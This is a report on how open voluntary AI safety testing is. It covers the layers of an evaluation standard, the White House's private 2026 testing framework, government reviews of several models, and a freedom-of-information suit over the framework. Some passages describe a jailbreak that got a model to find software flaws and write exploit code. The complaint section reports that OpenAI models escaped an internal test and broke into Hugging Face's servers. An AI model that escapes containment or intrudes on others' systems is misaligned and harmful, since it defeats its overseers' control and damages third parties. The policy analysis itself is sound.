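# Transparency of evaluation standards in voluntary AI safety testing

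## What a voluntary safety test consists of and which parts can be published

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to. Evaluators give the model questions or tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and study what it produces. Some evaluations measure capability in fields like hacking and biology, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer whose model proves very capable at hacking may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public, and a developer whose model misbehaves may disclose this or postpone the release.

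NPR reports that no law yet requires developers to submit to outside evaluation. In a voluntary testing scheme, a developer lets someone test its model anyway. Every scheme has an evaluation standard, the set of rules that determines which models the test covers, what the testers measure, how they run and score the test, and which results lead to which decisions. These rules may be public, partly public or secret. In August 2026, the White House privately explained one such set to selected companies and withheld it from everyone else.

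Companies have several reasons to agree to a safety test they could refuse. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argued that outside assessments help to validate its safety claims, guard against blind spots and foster trust. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, adds that outsiders bring independent methods and extra expertise. Only governments have some of that expertise, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) points to their knowledge of national-security fields such as cybersecurity. (CAISI and UK AISI are the American and British government testing institutes.) Voluntary schemes also let companies try different approaches without the threat of a penalty. These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and of the benefits they describe, only trust depends on the public seeing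 the rules.

The main voluntary promises date from 2023 and 2024. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, among them internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous or unwanted behaviour out of a model) and public reports on new models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the reports should cover tests of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That November, at Bletchley Park in England, governments and companies backed testing before and after release, with public trust as the aim; the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) left shared standards to follow "in due course". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three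 of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-deployment testing had yet to give the UK AI Safety Institute access. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds of intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text specifies who decides when such an exception applies.

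### The layers of a test

A promise to be open about testing can mean very different things, because a test has many parts and a tester can publish some without the others. Suppose, for example, that a government institute tests whether AI models can break into computer networks.

| Layer | In the invented test | Main reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model that solves more than half of a public set of hacking exercises | The rule may reveal an unannounced product |
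| Threat considered | A small criminal group without expert skills breaks into a hospital's network | It shows which attacks officials fear |
| Test items | 40 simulated networks, each with a hidden file to steal | Developers could train models on them |
| Elicitation and harness | A command line and standard hacking tools; ten attempts per network; safeguards off | Attackers could copy the method |
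| Scoring rule | A network counts as breached if the model steals the file at least once in ten attempts | Few |
| Threshold | 30% of networks breached, or 12 of 40 | Developers could aim just below it |
| Decision that follows | At or above the threshold, only vetted security firms get the model | It ties the hands of tester and developer |
| Who took part | The institute, the developer, and the contractor that built the networks | Commercial confidentiality |
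| Results | 9 of 40 networks breached, or 22.5% | They show which attacks work |

The first layer is the coverage rule, which determines whether there is anything to report. Small changes in its wording can change which models it covers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes one such change. In July 2023, the commitments covered models more powerful than any on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing flagship models without any of them being covered. An outsider who does not know the coverage rule cannot tell an exempt model from one the company forgot to test.

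The threat a test considers limits what a good result can show. A low score in the invented test might partly reassure a hospital worried about petty criminals, but it would do little to reassure a power grid operator worried about a foreign intelligence service. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to state the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the abilities it would require. Their standard has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and they expect it to extend easily to cybersecurity. It grades only the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for candidly describing a bad test.

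The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items, the individual questions or tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that a model trained on the items may score higher than it would on unseen ones, and that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. According to *LLM Olympiad* (2026), private items also make it harder for outsiders to interpret why a score changed. The rules of a test can still be shared when its items are private. NIST, the American standards agency, launched a voluntary programme in July 2026 that gives all participants common metrics and scoring but hides the test data from them. Its first tasks concern image analysis, not dangerous capabilities,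 according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). McCaslin and colleagues would also have developers publish at least one sample item, with the sensitive parts redacted, and say whether its difficulty is typical. The institute in the example could publish one of its forty networks and lose little.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and manages its context, the information it can see. Changing either can affect a score as much as changing the model. Suppose that the invented test's 400 attempts, ten on each of 40 networks, produced 24 successful thefts across nine networks, and that the model succeeded more than half the time on only one network. The published scoring rule, which counts every network breached at least once, gives 22.5%. The average success rate per attempt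 is 6%, and a rule that counted only networks breached in most attempts would give 2.5% from the same transcripts. With thirty attempts per network instead of ten, the model might well have breached thirteen networks and crossed the threshold. A reader can learn little from the 22.5% without knowing the scoring rule and how the testers elicited and ran the model.

Companies accept much of this in principle. OpenAI set out advice on outside testing in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and its summary in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that comprehensive disclosure, even to evaluators alone,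 can expose trade secrets and details that attackers could exploit after a leak. But reporting that a test allowed ten attempts, with standard tools and safeguards off, is unlikely to help an attacker, and readers can learn a lot from it.

OpenAI's summary does not mention the threshold or the decision. Each of these two layers can fit in a sentence and contains no attack technique, so the security case for hiding them is weak. The most important fact about a threshold is when the tester set it, because someone who has already seen a score of 22.5% can always find good reasons for a threshold of 30%. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the evaluators fixed those scores before the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists hashing as an option for testers who need to keep the plan private for a time. The tester writes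 the threshold in a file, computes from the file a short string of characters that any later edit would change, and publishes the string before the test begins. Once the tester releases the file, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the threshold has not changed.

The rules for acting on a test's results are easy to leave out. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) points out that when the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, its press release did not define an actionable finding or name any consequence for ignoring one.

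The remaining two layers are the participants and the results. A scheme can publish only the fact that a test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sees some merit in this, since it may make developers more willing to take part, but warns of a false sense of security if the public reads participation as proof of good practice. Publishing the result as "below the threshold" still leaves out the uncertainty in the score. With a sample of only forty networks, a 95% confidence interval around the invented score runs from about 12% to about 38%, which extends to both sides of the threshold. It also leaves out whether the developer submitted earlier versions of the model without disclosing their scores, which is one of the questions that *Evaluation Cards* proposes evaluators answer.

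When a detail really is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Readers then have to trust that body instead of the developer. This is often an improvement, provided the body has no stake in the result.

### Accountability, comparability and warranted trust

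Accountability exists when someone outside can hold a party to a stated rule. In the hypothetical test, this requires publishing at least the threshold, the decision and the result. If the institute publishes the 22.5% result but not the 30% threshold, nobody outside can tell whether a general release complies with the rule. The institute may still be able to hold the developer to a secret standard, but nobody outside can hold the institute to it.

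Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on the White House commitments, using what the companies had published up to the end of 2024. The commitments included no criterion for when a company had done enough, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have kept its word in private. The scores are therefore a weak measure of conduct but a rather good measure of accountability, because nobody can hold a company to a promise if keeping it leaves no public evidence.

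Two test results are comparable if they mean the same thing, which does not always require identical tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes scoring answers, which should always follow the same criteria, from obtaining them. If the aim is to find the most that each model can do, different models may need different prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. Readers then need to know what each evaluator did, but they seldom have that information. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Results can also be comparable when the test is secret. An institute that runs the same secret test on every model in the same way can rank the models, but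 outsiders who see the ranking will not know what the test measured.

Trust is a willingness to rely on a claim, here the claim that a model which passed is safe enough. Trust is warranted when people rely on the claim in proportion to the evidence. A testing scheme can produce a lot of trust without any of it being warranted. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Customers trusted both companies. So a rise or fall in public confidence after a test is not in itself a success or a failure.

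### What a pass tells an outsider

An illustrative calculation shows how knowledge of the standard changes the value of a pass. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, and that 10% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones pass the test. Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 acceptable. The passes comprise 20 dangerous models and 720 acceptable ones, so for someone who knows the test, the chance that a passed model is dangerous is

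20 / (20 + 720) = 20 / 740 ≈ 2.7%.

Now suppose that outsiders hear only "passed". They think it equally likely that the test is the one above or a formality that every model passes. Under a formality all 200 dangerous and all 800 acceptable models pass. With equal weight on the two possibilities, the expected number of dangerous passes is (20 + 200) / 2 = 110, and the expected number of passes is (740 + 1,000) / 2 = 870. The chance of danger after a pass becomes

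110 / 870 ≈ 12.6%.

That is more than four times as high, for the same model and the same test. It is also slightly above the midpoint between 2.7% and the 20% that applies if the test is a formality. This is because a formality produces more passes, so a pass raises the probability that the test was a formality from 50% to about 57%.

If the test is real, keeping its rules secret denies the developer credit it has earned. If the test is a formality but the public takes it for a real one, people believe a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, when the true figure is 20%. Only a real test can fail a model, so a model that fails has a 69% chance of being dangerous (180 of 260 failed models) whether or not outsiders know the rules.

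The example relies on several assumptions. It assumes that outsiders know how common dangerous models are and how often the real test errs, whereas a published standard would at best let experts estimate the error rates. The 50% chance that the test is a formality is arbitrary, and with a 10% chance the 12.6% falls to about 5%. The example also assumes that every model takes the test and every outcome becomes public, although in a voluntary scheme a developer can decline the test or withhold a failure. Finally, it assumes that publication doesn't make the test easier to pass. If developers could use the published rules to prepare, so that half of the dangerous models passed instead of a tenth, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous would be 100 / 820, or about 12.2%, and almost all of the gain from openness would be lost.

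## The White House framework of 2026 and its private briefings

The White House has kept its August 2026 framework private, so an outsider who wants to know what a pass means has to start with the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had put off an earlier signing, telling reporters, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Most of the order is about defending government and private computer systems. Only Section 3, a few hundred words long, deals with testing AI models before release.

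### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three officials sixty days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the Director of the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of CISA, the agency for civilian cyber defence). The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

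Under Section 3(a), these officials must build a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can hack. The process must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA and others. The wording doesn't make clear whether the Director sets the threshold, rules on each model, or does both. Another clause lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, so someone has to rule on individual models, and the Director is the only official the order authorizes to make a decision of this kind.

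Agencies are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The assessments may not reveal the threshold, since a developer could learn that its model had solved 31 of 50 secret tasks without learning whether the line was at 30 or at 40. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats the threshold as classified too. That is a natural reading, but the order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process, and a secret process could produce a public number. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order adds to the uncertainty by describing a process "against which industry may assess their models", which a company could hardly do without seeing at least part of the benchmark.

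Section 3(b) of the order calls for the voluntary framework, which officials were to design with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to select trusted partners who will get the model early. It is supposed to spell out the confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property requirements for that access. The order doesn't say how to choose trusted partners or require the list of them to be published.

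Under the order, government access can begin up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". Most press accounts instead count the 30 days back from public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The order would let government access begin on 1 September, 61 days before the public release. On the press's reading, the earliest date would be 2 October, the day after the banks got the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so a two-day review would satisfy the order. The order also sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and the public's.

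Section 3(c) makes the scheme voluntary. It provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause covers only Section 3, so it does not remove powers the government holds under other laws, such as export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days after the signing. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. If a review ran to day 45, or if officials pressed a company to submit its model, the company could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

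A model above the threshold becomes a covered frontier model, and the government may then see it early. The section specifies no consequence if the government dislikes what it sees.

The order also does not specify whether the framework may be published. It classifies the benchmarking process but contains no rule that the framework's details must stay unpublished, although CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* attributes such a rule to it. Withholding the framework was therefore a separate decision, which the administration made later.

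### How the terms became known

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was now talking to "many more" companies. The official added that even if things were unclassified, that did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

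Government staff went through the text with companies at the White House the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to release it, citing three people familiar with the discussions. Semafor reported that officials had told the companies this directly and had also told them about a public event later in August to promote the framework. The event would thus have promoted a framework that the public could not read.

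Accounts differ on which companies attended. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, counts more than ten firms, including Google. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. These accounts are compatible if officials held several sessions, as some of the reporting suggests.

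Those who were not invited are harder to identify because the coverage doesn't name most of them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers. But Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft all attended, and all three campaign for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The open-model developers who missed the briefing were mostly those without a large company behind them.

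Guests at the briefings left without a copy of the document. Officials did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September. Several had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes, but a company that wanted to check the final wording a month later could only ask someone who remembered it or ask the government. It was not obvious whom in the government to ask. People at the companies told CNN that the administration had not named a person or office to lead its dealings with them. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were all leading parts of the work.

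The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and provides that none of its terms should restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Several kinds of official would take part in the review, with no single agency in charge.

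The reported definition of a covered model differs from the order's, which refers to "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on a benchmark. Of the reported definition's three parts, only closed source is easy to check. The sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear meaning. One of them described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean". The reported wording may be a first filter and the secret benchmark the real test, but no public source confirms this.

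Set against the layers of an evaluation standard, the published order and the leaks leave most of the test in the dark:

| Layer | In the published order | In press accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a cyber-capability threshold | Closed-source, "state-of-the-art" models with national security risks |
| Threat considered | Advanced cyber capabilities, with no attacker or target | No detail |
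| Test items | Classified | No detail |
| Elicitation and harness | Not stated; part of a classified process | No detail |
| Scoring rule | Not stated; part of a classified process | No detail |
| Threshold | Not stated | No figure or description |
| Decision that follows | Up to 30 days' government access and a joint choice of trusted partners | Limits on staff access during the review; no consequence for a bad result |
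| Who took part | Agencies, but no duty to name developers | Various officials, with no lead office |
| Results | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No duty to publish |

A plain description of the threshold would help developers more than a number alone, because "31 of 50" means little to someone who cannot see the fifty tasks. If officials wrote, for example, that the scheme covers any model able to break into a defended company network without human help, a developer could judge roughly whether its model was covered.

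By mid-September, the White House had not indicated when it might release the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A freedom-of-information suit has sought the text, which appears to have remained private into December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met AI companies on 3 December to set dates for new internal controls, but those dates apply to the separate accord that the companies signed in September.

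### Reviews before the framework

Before the framework existed, the government had intervened in at least two major releases and had early access to a third model. Semafor reported on 4 August that the framework would probably mirror reviews already under way, so these cases are the best public evidence of what officials look for, although they do not show how the framework itself works.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations after the government gave its approval on 26 June.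 The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

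Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but they bear on what criterion officials could have used, which the public record does not show. If officials were asking whether Fable 5 gave an attacker something new, a result that eight other models could match would count heavily against a ban. If they were asking whether anyone could get past the safeguards, the Amazon report was enough to justify a ban, but the same criterion would justify banning every model on the market, since Anthropic holds that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

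The reason for lifting the controls is not much clearer. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reports that it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. By this account, the government's own testers thought well of the same safeguards that had just led the government to restrict the model abroad. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes a public post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the administration's order of four weeks earlier, which had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

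Lutnick also wrote privately to Anthropic. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the letter said the company had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), from the minor outlet News Anyway, quotes the letter as saying that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them. It is the closest thing to a named criterion in the episode, but it identifies a type of risk without specifying a level.

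Anthropic had let the American government, UK AISI and private groups red-team the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, but this cooperation did not protect it from a ban three days after release. In Anthropic's view, the problem was that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It proposed to score each one on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. A published scale would at least have given the two sides common criteria to argue over. By the company's account, the Amazon technique would score low on capability. It might score higher on ease of use, since it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

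Two weeks later, OpenAI faced a different form of intervention. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and had limited the launch at the government's request. It also said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default". It released the models generally on 9 July.

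Accounts differ on whether OpenAI chose the partners and told the government, or waited for the government's approval. OpenAI said it shared their participation with the government, which could mean it simply notified officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. Ghaffary and Eastland also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the partners as approved by the administration.

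The reported reason was the model's ability. According to Quartz (2026), CAISI carried out the evaluation, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and skills in coding, biology and cybersecurity were among the things that drew scrutiny. No account specifies a level of skill. The inclusion of biology is odd because the threshold in Section 3 of the order covers only cyber capabilities. Either officials had a broader standard than the order's, or they had no fixed standard yet and looked at whatever worried them.

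Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports. No reason or criterion has been made public, and no delay is known.

### GPT-6 Astra

The first known review after the framework's completion was of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's own highest level of cybersecurity risk. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. He also stressed the value of working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere.

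Little else about the review is public. Altman did not say how long it took, what threshold it used, what it found, or whether OpenAI changed anything because of it. "Productive" could describe a review that found serious flaws, or one that found none and finished early. His quoted remarks refer to safety institutes and do not mention the August framework, so the review may have followed the framework's terms, the older arrangements with CAISI, or a mixture of the two. The reason for the submission is also unstated, though a model that its own developer puts in the top risk category is an obvious candidate under any definition.

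CBS News notes that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Astra's case is therefore unusual mainly because Altman chose to talk about it.

### How private rules turn into public expectations

Most of the people who adjust their behaviour to the framework may never have read it. The framework influences them in several steps, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

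The briefed companies can plan ahead. Axios reports that companies wanted to know early whether models still in development were likely to fall under the framework, and three of them had a chance to influence the draft. How they used this knowledge is inference, but it gave them a clear advantage. A company that knows in advance that the government wants near-final models, and that its own staff may lose access for up to 30 days, can finish its internal work first and schedule the review for a quiet month. One that learns this on the day of submission may have its engineers locked out of the model in the last weeks before launch. Planning was still not easy, given the undefined terms and the ban on copies, but the briefed companies could make a better guess and had someone to call.

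Companies that missed the meeting must decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry these companies may stay out because they know too little. No company has publicly said it declined for this reason, so the effect remains a prediction.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how hard the choice is. Suppose that a company loses $1 million for each day its release slips, and would lose $5 million for each day that officials took the model off the market after launch. A review that delays the release by the full 30 days costs $30 million. A suspension as long as Fable 5's costs 18 × 5 = $90 million. Leaving other benefits aside, joining pays only if it lowers the chance of a suspension by more than

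30 / 90 ≈ 33 percentage points.

If the company knew that reviews usually delayed a launch by ten days, it would need a reduction of only 10 / 90, or about 11 points. If the review could run alongside work the company had to do anyway, joining might add almost no delay. An unbriefed company knows neither the likely delay nor how much protection joining would provide, and Fable 5 is a reason to doubt that the protection is large. Two sensible companies with the same model could therefore reach opposite decisions.

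Few companies face this choice, however. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave out many firms with less advanced systems. Officials told the meeting that the government would not seek voluntary tests of open-weight models for now, 高 reports, which spares their developers the delay. But some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", according to Nolan, and they do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted the same mark.

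That fear depends on how customers interpret the outcomes. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and technology sectors when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable. A buyer who had lived through that might naturally ask whether the next model had been reviewed, and take a yes as reassurance that it would stay available. There is so far no public evidence that buyers have changed suppliers for this reason.

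Allied governments have a similar problem. It is unclear whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Unless the US government tells them privately, British and EU officials would presumably have to infer which models it considers dangerous from the ones it delays.

Inferring the rule for government review from so few known cases is unreliable. The government might review any model above a certain level of hacking skill, or any notable release by one of the three biggest American developers. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber and Astra fit both rules. The rules would give different results only if a smaller company built a model that was very good at hacking, and no such case is public. That company would most need to know which rule applies, but it is less likely to have been at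 the briefing.

The last step is the advice that companies get from lawyers and other advisers. A lawyer can tell a client that Section 3(c) doesn't require anyone to submit a model, but will also know that the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 by letter, with immediate effect, and that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after a mere request. The cautious advice is to treat the voluntary step as expected. In a published analysis, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the Fable 5 directive the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. It is plausible that lawyers generally tell their clients to submit, but this is an inference because such advice is confidential.

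Some analysts doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom 高 interviewed, calls it a "soft compliance system" that is voluntary in name but leaves companies no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, described it to Semafor as a "de facto licensing regime". Both descriptions fit the events of June better than those of August and September, when no company is known to have refused a review or suffered for refusing one.

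Anthropic's promises may strengthen the expectation. On the day the controls ended, the company promised to give the government earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, share new safeguards for testing, report serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power. Some of this continued work the company had done for nearly two years. Competitors could still read the list, alongside the news of Fable 5's return, as what a company must offer to have good relations with Washington, though it is unknown whether any did.

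Companies would have had reason to cooperate even if the framework had never been written, because officials had shown what they could do to a model before it was finished. OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained of inconsistent reviews and hoped that the framework would bring order, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. On the eve of the briefing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for a credible framework with "defined criteria, timelines", CNN reports. A published text could have given companies a rule to replace their guesses from three awkward cases. Because the text stayed private, everyone outside the briefing still had to guess, and its undefined terms left even those who attended guessing about quite a few things.

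### The administration's case

The administration has defended voluntary engagement more fully than confidentiality. The White House's *Fact Sheet* argues that the private sector leads the world in AI, and that the government should therefore work with innovators and avoid what it calls the "top-down" regulation of the Biden years. On this view, new capabilities call for coordination on security, but a licence would slow the companies on which American dominance depends. Trump gave a similar reason for postponing the first signing.

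The record gives some support for this. GPT-5.6 Sol went from preview to general release in thirteen days, which few licensing agencies could match. The Fable 5 dispute, though obscure, ended in less than three weeks with a new safeguard in place. Anthropic called the resolution constructive, and Altman called Astra's review productive. These statements are weak evidence, though, because both companies will want a smooth review of their next model.

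The White House has offered little explanation for keeping the framework private beyond the official's remark about not broadcasting unclassified things, and it did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. One can argue for privacy based on the order itself. Developers hand over unreleased models and trade secrets, so they need assurances of confidentiality. A benchmark written with the NSA's help could reveal which attacks the agency knows about or fears. Private terms are also quicker to revise as models change, and companies may speak more frankly about a model's flaws when competitors and journalists are not listening.

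These are good reasons to protect the models, the secret tasks and the conversations. They justify little of the secrecy around the framework itself, which people who have read it say includes a definition of covered models, a 30-day period and rules about logs. A voluntary scheme can share its rules and keep its test data secret, as NIST's new evaluation programme does.

The Straits Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a significant say over safety reviews, partly in response to complaints that existing reviews were ad hoc. The *Fact Sheet* promises that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but a company that had to learn the rules for its next model from a news report, two days after its larger competitors had discussed them at the White House, might reasonably question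 that.

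## The lawsuit over the framework's text

Three days after White House staff went through the framework with selected companies, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. A requester who is refused can go to court. The resulting case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, has made the government describe what it is withholding and give legal reasons, but has not led to the text's release.

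### From request to refusal

On 7 August 2026 the group sent nearly identical requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched in July. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also told the agencies to release any part of a document that they could reasonably separate from the exempt parts. FOIA already requires this, but much of the later dispute concerns this requirement.

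The group also asked for expedited processing, which FOIA allows if the requester's main work is informing the public and the matter is urgent. On the tenth day, the deadline for deciding that request, ONCD replied that limited resources would delay its response beyond twenty days. According to Protect Democracy (2026), ONCD added that it would release the records "immediately" after its review, subject to exemptions. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed the deadline, and the science office told the group to resubmit its request by another route.

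Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal court in Washington and asked for the records by the end of the month. Its *Complaint* (2026) gives three reasons for the urgency. GOLD EAGLE relies on a law that protects companies when they share cybersecurity information, and that law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. New models were coming out every few weeks, so the rules might be out of date by the time an ordinary request produced them. And in July, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Outsiders working on that problem could not tell whether the government's review tested for it.

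In its complaint, the group asks for procedural material, including the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for granting or refusing access to a model. The complaint says that the group does not seek classified information, and that the benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage "are not the subject of these requests".

Within two weeks, the science office sent a first release of 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, got a copy from the plaintiffs. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), he reported that the pages disclosed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

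In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, any records that gave AI companies the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records showing the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer sought a general list of participating developers.

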